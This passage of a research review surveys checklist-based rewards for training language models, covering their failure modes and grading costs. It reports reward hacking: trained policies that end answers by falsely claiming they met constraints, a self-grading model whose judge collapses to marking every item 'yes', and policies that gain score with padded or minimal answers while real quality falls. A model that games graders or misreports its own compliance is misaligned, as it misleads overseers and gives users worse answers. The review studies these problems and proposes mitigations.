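| Trained with a bonus for particular words | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| Trained with a bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |

(Each column shows policies trained on the matching dataset.) Some of this damage would not have shown up on Arena-Hard, where the self-praising policy from the IFBench column scored 10.5, slightly above the untrained model's 10.3 and well above the 8.5 of the policy trained without a bias.

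The step numbers probably don't carry over to ordinary training, because few natural biases can be as strong as the bonus for a blessing or a boast. Wang and colleagues count a score above 0.5 as success on the task, so the bonus added about as much to the score as a passable answer would.

However, self-praise also appears without a bonus for it. Liu and Wang trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct online with several graders, including their own ReVeR, and tallied how the resulting policies ended their 541 IFEval responses.

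| Grader used in GRPO | Ends with a summary or self-assessment | Claims to have met the constraints |
|---|---|---|
| None (base policy) | 10 | 1 |
| Rubric-RM | 17 | 1 |
| Rubric-ARM | 133 | 56 |
| ReVeR | at most 23 | at most 2 |

The policy trained with Rubric-ARM ended responses by claiming to have met the constraints, but its scores don't support those claims. Its strict prompt-level score on IFEval fell from 72.1% to 63.4%, and its MulDimIF score fell from 51.7% to 39.3%. Its loose IFEval score rose slightly, from 74.5% to 75.4%. The loose version can ignore the last line of a response, so some of these closing remarks probably broke the constraints that the policy claimed to have met.

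The same policy's chat score on Arena-Hard, however, rose by 9.1 points, or by only 2.5 once the score was corrected for style. The same grader had slightly improved strict IFEval accuracy when it labelled fixed pairs for DPO, but it was harmful when the policy could adapt to it.

Liu and Wang point out that a judge without tools can check a claim of compliance only by reading the response, whereas ReVeR's judge can count the words. That can't be the whole explanation, because Rubric-RM's judge has no tools either, and the policy trained with it almost never made such claims. Both judges without tools also compare whole responses instead of grading each checklist item, so the 133 responses show what can happen when a judge reads a checklist but aren't evidence about item-level grading.

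### When a model grades itself

A policy can also serve as its own judge, which removes the need to run a second model. Dash and colleagues tried this, using the same parameters to write responses and answer the checklist questions. Without safeguards, the IFEval score fell from 73.9% at the start to 55.1% by step 400, while the measured reward rose.

A policy that shares parameters with its judge can raise its checklist score without answering better, a problem called "always-yes collapse". With a separate judge, the policy can increase its reward only by writing something that the judge scores more highly. When the two share parameters, each update to the policy also changes the judge, and it is easier for the judge to become more lenient than more accurate. Eventually the judge marks nearly every item "yes", and its scores no longer give the policy anything to learn from.

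The shared model is also likely to be overconfident about the responses it is most likely to write. Testing the judge on a fixed set of examples before training may not reveal this, because the judge has to be accurate on the responses the policy writes at each point in training.

Dash and colleagues keep training the judge on examples with known correct verdicts, mixed with examples replayed from earlier in training. They also add a penalty that discourages "yes" verdicts on checklists that a response is known to fail. They report that these two safeguards reduce reward inflation and that self-grading does not work without them.

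Freezing the judge would prevent this collapse, since its standards could no longer drift. In one comparison, Yoon and colleagues used a frozen copy of the starting policy to judge quality alongside verifier programs, and the trained policy still improved. However, a frozen judge keeps its original errors, so a policy can still learn to exploit them.

### When the checklist leaves something out

A judge can apply every item correctly and still reward a worse response. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this with the medical policy trained on GPT-OSS-120B's verdicts, where undeserved credit was fairly rare. The three panel members compared the trained policy's responses with those of the untrained model. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they were given the checklist, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they weren't.

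They also rated the responses from 1 to 7 on five qualities. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10, conciseness by 2.91 and overall quality by 1.02.

This may be because the checklists mostly reward a response for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. In a sample of 12,956 items, these inclusion items carried 90.2% of the weight, while items that check whether claims are true or that forbid something carried only 8.6%. During training, the share of inclusion items that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of truth-checking and prohibition items it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Responses grew much longer and contained more claims, including more false ones.

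This imbalance is hard to avoid because a doctor can list the facts a good answer should contain, but not every way an answer might mislead. Mahmoud and colleagues call the evidence correlational, since they didn't train a policy on rebalanced checklists to see whether the damage went away.

A stronger judge reduced the loss in overall quality. In comparisons without a checklist, replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge cut the loss from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. Even the science policy won only 37.6% of its comparisons with the model it started from.

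Judging without a checklist is also imperfect, because judges can disagree. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two judges, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-luna, compared a policy trained on summed checklist items with the untrained model. In medicine, both preferred the untrained model, one in 65.7% of pairs and the other in 93.6%. In science, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred it in 1.2% of pairs and GPT-5.6-luna in 90.3%. The evidence that training made answers worse is therefore stronger in medicine than in science.

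### Passing the program with a worse answer

Yoon and colleagues used GRPO to train models in five configurations, from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, with verifier programs providing the whole reward. On IFBench, the average share of prompts on which a response met every constraint rose from 27.0% to 44.9%. But average quality, which GPT-5.6 Sol rated from 1 to 10, fell from 4.51 to 2.96.

Quality fell most, by 2.05 points on average, where the starting model failed a check and the trained one passed. It also fell by 1.26 points where both passed, so the trained policies were giving worse answers even to prompts the starting model could already handle.

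Yoon and colleagues explain the problem with Bayes' rule. For a request x, a set of constraints c and a response y,

p(y | x, c) ∝ p(c | y, x) · p(y | x)

The programs measure whether the response meets the constraints, which corresponds to the first factor on the right. They don't measure p(y | x), how likely the response would be as an answer to the request alone. The response "No. 0 1 2 3 4," scores well on the constraint but is a very unlikely answer to a request for an explanation.

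Their method, CALIF, adds this missing information without a second judge. Before training, the starting model answers each request once with the constraints and once without them. CALIF then calculates the average log-probability per token of both answers, given the request alone, and uses them as a lower and an upper limit. Responses in training fall into one of three ranges:

- If the new response is less likely than the lower limit, it earns only the programs' reward.
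- If it lies between the limits and passes at least one check, it earns an extra 0.1.
- If it is more likely than the upper limit, it earns nothing.

The results for Qwen3-1.7B show why there is an upper limit, even though one might expect a likely answer to be a good one.

| Reward | Constraints met (%) | Quality (1–10) | Length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.2 | 3.98 | 485 |
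| Programs only | 41.4 | 2.16 | 152 |
| Programs plus a bonus for likelihood | 36.8 | 1.91 | 1,677 |
| CALIF without the lower limit | 43.0 | 2.16 | 106 |
| CALIF without the upper limit | 30.7 | 3.51 | 780 |
| CALIF | 28.8 | 4.01 | 550 |

When the reward simply rose with likelihood, the policy wrote long, repetitive text, because repeated phrases are easy to predict. Without the lower limit, it went back to very short answers. Fixing one shortcut led the policy to another until both limits were in place.

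Across the five configurations, CALIF reached 34.6% on constraints with an average quality of 4.59. It kept quality at the starting level but lost more than half of the gain in constraint following. Some of that gain was presumably worth little, since it came from answers like the string of five numbers. A stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model doesn't achieve the same result. When Yoon and colleagues raised that penalty until Qwen3-1.7B recovered its original quality, the share of prompts with every constraint met was only 23.0%.

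The improvement also appeared on tests that judge a response against written criteria. On three such benchmarks, including FollowBench, CALIF beat the starting models in 40 of 45 comparisons, while training on programs alone did so in 14. The Tülu 3 8B model's hard satisfaction rate on FollowBench was 65.3% before training, 58.9% after training on programs alone and 67.9% after training with CALIF.

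RLCF averages each program's result with a judge's score, which should reduce the reward for empty answers. Yoon and colleagues tested something similar by giving the 0.1 bonus to responses that a 30-billion-parameter judge rated above average. The resulting answers were slightly better than CALIF's but met fewer constraints. On Tülu 3 8B, for instance, quality was 5.43 against CALIF's 5.23, and the constraint score was 26.9% against 29.8%. The judge used the same rating prompt as the final evaluation, which gave it an advantage.

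### Dropping items at random

If a checklist never changes, a policy that can satisfy an item such as "well organised" by opening every answer with a bulleted summary earns the same reward for doing so at every training step. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, try to prevent this by removing a random part of each checklist at every step. They score all responses to a prompt on the same remaining items, so the scores stay comparable.

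GPT-4o-mini judged the Qwen3 models' answers during training. Every 20 steps, a reference judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the models on two benchmarks outside the training data, HealthBench-Hard and ResearchQA (a set of research questions). Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter medical model's reference score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its score from the training judge kept rising to 72%. In science, the reference score fell about 22 points from its peak.

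The table shows the reference scores for the 8-billion-parameter policies. The late scores are averages over steps 400 to 600.

| Items dropped | HealthBench-Hard, peak | HealthBench-Hard, late | ResearchQA, peak | ResearchQA, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. With half the items removed, the science policy lost 16.4 points from its peak by step 600, compared with 21.5 without dropout. Stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have produced a better science policy (67.5%) than training with dropout to the end. But a developer needs a reference judge to identify that peak, and Yang and colleagues put its cost at about 20 times that of the training judge. Dropout adds no cost, so it is most useful when frequent checks are too expensive.

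The gains were less consistent in smaller models. At 4 billion parameters, dropping half the items worked better in medicine, but dropping 30% worked better in science. At 1.7 billion, dropping half made no difference to the late medical score. When Yang and colleagues tried dropping 60% in the 8-billion-parameter medical run, the policy did slightly worse than without dropout.

Near-duplicate items weaken the effect of random item removal, because the policy can still earn reward from whichever copy remains. If two items check the same requirement and each is independently removed half the time, both are removed only a quarter of the time. Block dropout groups similar items and removes each group as a whole half the time. It improved the reference score in both subjects and at every model size.

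Yang and colleagues also tested POW3R, which does roughly the opposite by giving more weight to items on which a group's responses differ. Late in training, its medical score was 27.0%, compared with 28.2% for ordinary training. They suggest that the extra weight falls on the items that the policy is learning to game. DIVA's variance weights are similar, so they may carry the same risk.

### Making items count together

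*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes more of the problem to adding up the item scores, which lets a policy offset a missed emergency with several easy pieces of advice. The paper tests this incentive by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 medical prompts and recording how the reward changes.

| Edit to the answer | Items summed | Same items, grouped | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
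| Name something on the checklist without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

A paraphrase that kept the meaning changed each reward by about one point, so smaller changes mean little. When the items are summed, mentioning something adds far more to the score than giving the key advice.

ProRubric, the paper's proposed remedy, sorts a checklist into two to five groups that follow the stages of a medical protocol, such as ruling out emergencies and deciding where the patient should go. A response earns credit for a group only if it meets every item in it. Each group also has a failure condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the credit regardless of the rest of the response. In practice, a language model rewrites each group as a single description, and the judge gives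 one verdict on it.

The next table shows Qwen3-4B's results after training on each kind of reward. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's detailed criteria, the kind of score that training is meant to raise. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that doctors agreed on and training did not use. DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded both.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
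| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Items summed | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Items summed, shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same items, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One score after reading the checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Summing the checklist items halved appropriateness, and cutting the length of answers by 42% hardly helped. Grouping the same items without changing their wording recovered about a third of the loss, which is good evidence that the way items are combined matters. It also suggests that what checklists leave out, which Mahmoud and colleagues blame for the problem, is only part of the explanation.

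Omissions probably still matter, because every reward in the table left the policy well below the untrained model on appropriateness. ProRubric adds up its group scores, so a policy can still gain by writing more. Its answers averaged 9,800 characters after training, up from 3,000 before. The edits in the earlier table show the same weakness, since under ProRubric, naming one item without discussing it regains exactly the points lost by deleting the key advice.

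ProRubric isn't clearly better than the simpler method of having a judge read the original checklist and give one overall score. The two methods produced almost the same policy in medicine, and Gunjal and colleagues had already found the single-score method the best of those they tried. ProRubric did have a clear advantage in science, where it recovered 7.5 points of appropriateness, compared with at most 3.2 for the other ways of combining the original items.

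Supervised finetuning on example responses from the same dataset did even better on the medical criteria, raising appropriateness to 66.3 and scoring slightly higher than ProRubric on HealthBench (35.1% against 34.7%). But it lowered accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, from 65.2% to 59.5%, while ProRubric left it almost unchanged.

The harm from summed checklists varies by domain. Appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. The paper doesn't explain the increase in writing.

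### Are learned reward models any safer?

Policies exploit learned reward models too. In 2023, Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that as training raises the reward model's score, a more trusted "gold" score rises and then falls. Yang and colleagues found the same pattern with checklists.

Checklists make the problem easier to examine, since Mahmoud and colleagues could trace undeserved credit to particular items and sort the mistakes by type. But finding the errors afterwards doesn't mean a policy takes longer to exploit them.

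None of these studies trains the same policy separately against a reward model and a checklist for the same amount of time and tracks both runs with the same reference judge. The EvoLM experiment comes closest because it used both kinds of reward, but it compares only benchmark scores after training. It is therefore unknown which kind of reward a policy learns to exploit sooner.

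## What does grading every item cost, and how can it be cut?

RLCF uses far more computing power to grade responses than to train on them. Viswanathan and colleagues report that grading took 92 hours on a machine with eight H100 graphics processors, while DPO took about three. Grading therefore used 736 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one processor running for an hour) and training about 24, a ratio of roughly 31 to 1. The researchers describe this much computation as infeasible for many practitioners. After grading, the filter discards 60% of the pairs, so about 440 GPU-hours went to grading pairs that DPO never used.

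### Counting the judgments

RLCF grades two responses to each of 130,000 instructions, and the judge gives 25 scores for every checklist item. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* doesn't give the average number of items per checklist. The three checklists in its table of scored examples have two, two and five items, not counting the universal requirement. The counts below are based on six items per checklist.

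| Grader | Prompts to read | Scores to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist judge, 25 samples per item | 1,560,000 | 39,000,000 |
| Single-score judge, 25 samples per response | 260,000 | 6,500,000 |
| Reward model | 260,000 | 260,000 |

Six items per checklist may be too low, since checklists in some other datasets are longer. *Think-with-Rubrics* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an average of 8.66 items for the OpenRubrics data, which would mean about 56 million scores. The human-written checklists in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) average 10.4 items for general prompts and 18.0 for expert ones.

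The judge also does more work per prompt than a reward model does. Both read the request and the response, but the judge also reads RLCF's grading instructions, which run to roughly 700 words. Suppose, for illustration, that the instructions take 1,000 tokens and the request and response take 500. The computation needed to read a token is roughly proportional to a model's size, so the 72-billion-parameter judge would need about 48 times as much computation to read the prompts as the 27-billion-parameter Skywork reward model. The judge also has to generate its scores.

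### Taking fewer samples

The simplest way to reduce grading is to sample fewer scores per item from the judge. Viswanathan and colleagues repeated the grading with 3, 5 and 10 scores per item, then trained a policy on each set. The last column shows the random error in an item's average score if single scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the same invented figure as before.

| Samples per item | Grading time (hours) | Hours per sample | Random error (points) |
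|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32 | 10.7 | 8.7 |
| 5 | 40 | 8.0 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 72 | 7.2 | 4.7 |
| 25 | 92 | 3.7 | 3.0 |

Grading with 25 samples took less than three times as long as grading with 3, even though that is about eight times as many samples. The judge's software, vLLM, can produce several outputs from one prompt, so the judge reads the long prompt once and then writes a short number 25 times. Reading the prompt is probably most of the computation.

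That explanation doesn't fit the times exactly, because each extra sample should then add the same amount of time. Going from 5 to 10 samples added 6.4 hours per extra sample, but going from 10 to 25 added only 1.3 hours. Something else probably differed between the runs, such as how efficiently the software grouped its requests, so the times are only a rough guide to what another developer would save.

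Taking five samples from the judge instead of 25 cut the grading time by more than half and kept most of the benefit. The number of samples made little difference to the policies' results on IFEval and InFoBench. On FollowBench, the gains were less consistent with fewer than 25 samples, and content and situation constraints were affected most. Viswanathan and colleagues suggest that a noisy score is good enough most of the time, but that difficult or ambiguous constraints need a less noisy one.

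This is plausible, because a judge's scores should vary more on whether an answer accounts for inflation, for example, than on whether it contains a table. Noise also affects the choice of training pairs, since a random error on one item can get two equally good responses through the filter. But FollowBench's content score is also noisy, so some of the apparent loss could be due to chance.

A developer could also take the samples in two stages. Grading every pair with 3 samples would take 32 hours, and grading the 40% that pass the filter with 25 would take about 37 more, for a total of 69 hours, a quarter less than the original 92. Viswanathan and colleagues didn't try this. The noisier first stage would let some poor pairs through and reject some good ones.

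### Grading all the items in one call

RLCF sends the judge a separate prompt for each checklist item, so the judge reads the same response six times if the checklist has six items. It could instead read the response once and return all six verdicts.

In *RubricEM*, Li, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) train agents that search for information and write long reports, using one judge call to score each attempt on all its criteria. Each training step covers 32 questions with eight attempts at each, so scoring takes 256 calls. The judge also writes the criteria for four stages of the work, from planning to the final answer, in one call per question, which brings the total to 288. If each attempt had ten criteria and the judge scored them separately, scoring alone would take 2,560 calls.

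Li and colleagues estimate that RubricEM's judge costs 60% to 70% less than the one in DR Tulu, an earlier system that scores each item separately. The difference reflects model prices as well as the combined calls. RubricEM's judge is Gemini 3 Flash, which costs more per token than the GPT-4.1-mini that scores items in DR Tulu, but less than the GPT-4.1 that writes them. The estimate doesn't compare the accuracy of combined and separate verdicts.

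Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, measured how cost and grading quality changed with the number of items graded in one session. Their judge, Gandalf, is an agent that opens the spreadsheets, slides and other files another agent produced for an investment-banking task and checks them against a checklist. The test set has 24 tasks with 67 to 128 items each. Two bankers judged every item, and a senior reviewer settled their disagreements. In the table, F1 measures how well Gandalf detected unmet items, and the cost is for one pass through all 24 tasks.

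| Items per session | F1, unmet items | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.870 | $71.85 |
| 8 | 0.874 | $43.10 |
| 16 | 0.880 | $25.72 |
| 32 | 0.873 | $15.52 |
| 64 | 0.858 | $9.87 |

Grading 64 items per session instead of 4 cut the cost by 86% and lowered F1 by only 0.012. Sessions of 16 items gave the highest F1 but cost 2.6 times as much as sessions of 64. The differences in F1 are small, so the peak at 16 may be noise, but very small sessions clearly cost much more without making the judge noticeably more accurate.

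AutoRubric, another judge in the same study, grades each item in a separate call and sends the complete record of the agent's work every time, which came to about 357,000 tokens per request. With GPT-5.4, a single task cost $189, and Dücker and colleagues stopped the run. Gandalf graded all 24 tasks with the same model for $49.46.

RLCF would probably save less, because a chat response is much shorter than a folder of spreadsheets. Combining the items could also make the judge's verdicts less independent. A judge that has just failed a response on one item may be more likely to fail it on the next, which would strengthen the halo effect. Dücker and colleagues didn't train a policy with Gandalf's verdicts, so their results don't show how a small loss of F1 would affect training.

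### Reusing what the judge has already read

Separate calls can avoid reprocessing the text their prompts share at the start. As a language model processes a prompt, it stores intermediate results for each token in a KV cache. These results depend only on the text up to that token, so another call that begins with the same text can reuse them.

In *Baichuan-M3*, the Baichuan-M3 Team (2026) trained a medical model using a judge that grades each checklist item separately. Every prompt starts with the judge's instructions, the output format and the conversation, and ends with the item. The software groups calls that share an opening so that the judge can reuse the stored computation for it. The team says this substantially reduces the time taken but gives no figure.

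RLCF's prompt puts the question at the end, so the judge can process the text before it once and reuse that work for every question. Suppose again that the instructions take 1,000 tokens, the request and response together take 500, and each question takes 20. Processing six separate prompts from the beginning means processing 9,120 tokens. Processing the shared 1,500 tokens once and then the six questions takes only 1,620, or 82% fewer. The judge gets the same text either way, so in principle this shouldn't reduce accuracy. The saving applies only to reading the prompt, and the judge still has to generate a score for every sample.

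*Baichuan-M3* also describes a way to shorten each training step. The judge starts grading as soon as the policy finishes a response, while the training software calculates how probable the response was under earlier versions of the policy. This saves time but doesn't reduce the judge's computation.

The team also used a separate fact checker, which splits responses into single claims and searches medical sources for evidence. One training step can produce thousands of claims, but several responses to the same question often make the same ones. The system therefore stores each verdict and reuses it when an identical or very similar claim appears. The share of claims with a stored verdict rose from below 40% early in training to about 80%, and the number of searches fell by about 85%. The main risk is that the system treats two different claims as the same, for example when they differ only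 in the dose of a drug.

Storing verdicts for reuse would help mainly with items that check facts. A verdict on whether a drug treats a disease applies to any response that makes the claim. Most checklist verdicts are less reusable because they depend on the particular response. For example, a grader that has judged one condolence letter tactful still has to judge the next one.

### Choosing a cheaper judge

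A smaller judge uses less compute per call. Yu and colleagues trained one by distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one's outputs. They had a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model grade responses from 2,000 OpenRubrics examples, kept only the verdicts that matched the dataset's preference labels, and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on them. The smaller model grades a whole checklist in one pass, so it also needs fewer calls than a judge that grades each item separately.

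After this training, the small judge's accuracy on 1,500 new pairs of responses rose from 86.3% to 93.2%. OpenRubrics records which response is better, not which items each one meets, so this is probably how often the judge's checklist scores favoured the better response. The judge's accuracy on individual items could be lower. Yu and colleagues don't report how much time or money the smaller judge saves, but a model with a quarter of the parameters should need about a quarter of the computation per token.

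A developer can also compare existing models on accuracy and price before training starts. Rezaei and colleagues collected human verdicts on checklist items for 1,000 prompts, with two to six responses to each. They measured how well various models, acting as judges, separated the items people marked as met from the rest. Their measure was AUC, on which guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. The judges averaged 0.811 on general prompts and 0.768 on expert ones. The same models offered the best combinations of accuracy and price for both kinds of prompt, and Rezaei and colleagues chose GPT-4.1-mini.

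Dücker and colleagues made a similar comparison by running Gandalf with eight models, grading each task in two sessions.

| Gandalf's model | F1, unmet items | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.719 | $6.16 |
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 0.847 | $7.58 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.864 | $9.81 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 0.883 | $14.00 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 0.849 | $19.83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.866 | $45.17 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.895 | $48.62 |
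| GPT-5.4 | 0.892 | $49.46 |

The scores for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from one pass, and the others from three. GPT-5.4-Mini scored within 0.009 of GPT-5.4 at 28% of the cost. The cheapest model was poor value because it saved less than four dollars compared with Gemini 3 Flash and scored 0.145 lower. Token price doesn't reliably predict the total cost. Gemini 3.8 Flash cost more to run than Gemini 3.1 Pro because it made about 1.5 times as many calls, read more text in each and reasoned for longer.

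A test before training can still make a cheaper judge look more reliable than it is, because the policy may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, as Mahmoud and colleagues' policies did with GPT-4o-mini. Testing the judge again on responses from later in training would give a better idea of how much grading accuracy is lost by using it.

Some developers can avoid a separate judge. Verifier programs use almost no compute on the items they can check, and a policy can grade its own responses if safeguards stop it from answering "yes" to every item.

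### Paying once or at every step

A developer has to grade RLCF's fixed pairs only once, however many models or DPO settings use them. If three models share the pairs, grading works out to about 245 GPU-hours per model.

Online training needs new verdicts at every step, but it doesn't always require more grading in total than RLCF. RLCF graded 260,000 responses, which an online run with 256 responses per step would reach after about 1,000 steps. Yu and colleagues' online run reached its best results after around 90 steps of this size, or about 23,000 responses, while RubricEM's main run used 1,400 steps, or about 358,000. The larger difference is that each new online run needs its own grading, even if it repeats an earlier run with a different setting.

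Slow judging can also leave the training hardware idle. At RLCF's speed, grading 256 responses would take about five and a half minutes on eight H100s. RubricEM's main run reserved 10,368 GPU-hours over 20 days. Li and colleagues used four machines for the first week, then switched to two because calls to outside services were limiting the speed. Those services include the search tools as well as the judge, so the judge wasn't necessarily the main cause.

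A detailed judge's cost grows quickly under these conditions. Gandalf costs about 41 cents per response when it grades 64 items per session. At that price, grading a run of 1,400 steps with 256 responses each would cost roughly $147,000. With four items per session, it would cost over $1 million. These figures are only illustrative, because few training prompts have a hundred items and several files to inspect.

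Updating the checklists during training takes more compute. At each step, Rezaei and colleagues use another model, o3-mini, to compare eight pairs of responses to a prompt and write new items based on their differences. This adds about eight items per prompt, so the judge has nearly twice as many to grade for general prompts. Scores on Arena-Hard rose from 52.4% with fixed human-written checklists to 56.5% with the better version of the method, and scores on length-controlled AlpacaEval rose from 28.0% to 30.4%.

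A learned reward model requires collecting preferences and training first, but it can then score each response in a single pass. Viswanathan and colleagues used two reward models that others had built, so their figures exclude that initial work. RLCF had no ready-made preference data, but its judge was also a model that others had already trained.

If F is the cost of building a reward model, and a run costs J to grade with a checklist judge and R to score with the reward model, the reward model becomes cheaper after

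F / (J − R)

runs. A developer who trains many policies on similar tasks can spread F widely, and one who downloads a suitable reward model pays none of it. Checklists are more likely to be cheaper for a few runs in a field with no preference data, particularly if a model can write them.

Much of that advantage disappears when people write the checklists. Rezaei and colleagues' training data contains more than 49,000 human-written items for about 3,400 prompts. On their general prompts, policies trained with human-written checklists scored 61.0% on held-out checklists, compared with 58.8% for those trained with checklists written by o3-mini. That test favours the human-written checklists because people wrote its items too. On length-controlled AlpacaEval, policies trained with the cheaper o3-mini checklists did just as well, scoring 28.2% against 28.0%.
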